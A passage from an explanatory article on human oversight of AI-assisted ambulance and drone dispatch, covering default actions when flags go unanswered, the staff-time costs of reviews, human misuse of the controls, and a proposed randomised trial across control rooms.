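| If nobody answers | Place an order that protects the reserve | Divert before entering the bad weather |

The stock manager has time to recalculate the order, ask a colleague about a large change, and consult the hospitals. In the meantime, he can ask the supplier to reserve stock so that he can decide later, though the supplier may charge for it.

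Circling uses the drone's battery, so the planner must keep enough power to circle and still reach a landing site. If no one answers a flag, the ambulance should by default keep going, because delay can kill the patient, but the drone should land, because a laboratory sample can usually wait. If the sample is urgent or the landing site is crowded, the people who set the limits may need a different default.

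### What the design costs

Even short questions cause delay. A five-second pause on each of 100 flagged calls would add about eight minutes in total. Later reviews take staff time instead. If reviewers spend ten minutes on each of 150 calls out of every thousand, they need 25 hours per thousand calls.

People can also misuse the controls. A dispatcher who dislikes the ring road might falsely report it as blocked, which would divert other crews. A hospital might exaggerate its needs to get more fluid in a shortage. The service can let unconfirmed reports expire quickly and ask another crew to verify them. But if it demands proof before acting, it will miss the few seconds in which a true report could have helped.

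Researchers know little about whether designs like this improve results. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* identifies observations of how people contest AI systems already in use as a "blind spot" in the research. An ambulance service with several control rooms could test the design by introducing it in a few rooms chosen at random, then comparing their response times, missed faults and mistaken overrides with those of the other rooms.
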